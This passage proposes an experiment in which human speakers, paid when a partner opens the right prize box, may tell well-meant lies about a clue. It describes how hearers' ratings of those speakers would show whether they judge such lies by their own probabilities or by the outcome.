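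In a direct test, each participant could see a different set of past draws and form an opinion about which of two boxes contains a prize. The experimenter would then show both members of a pair the same new clue, and pay the speaker only if the hearer opened the right box. One group of speakers could describe their past draws, and another could only make claims about the clue. Lies in the second group would show how far speakers trusted their own priors, and the experimenter, who knows how often each box contains the prize, could calculate whether the lies helped. After learning of the lie, hearers would rate the speaker once before opening the box and once after, which would show whether they judge a benevolent lie by their own probabilities or by the outcome.
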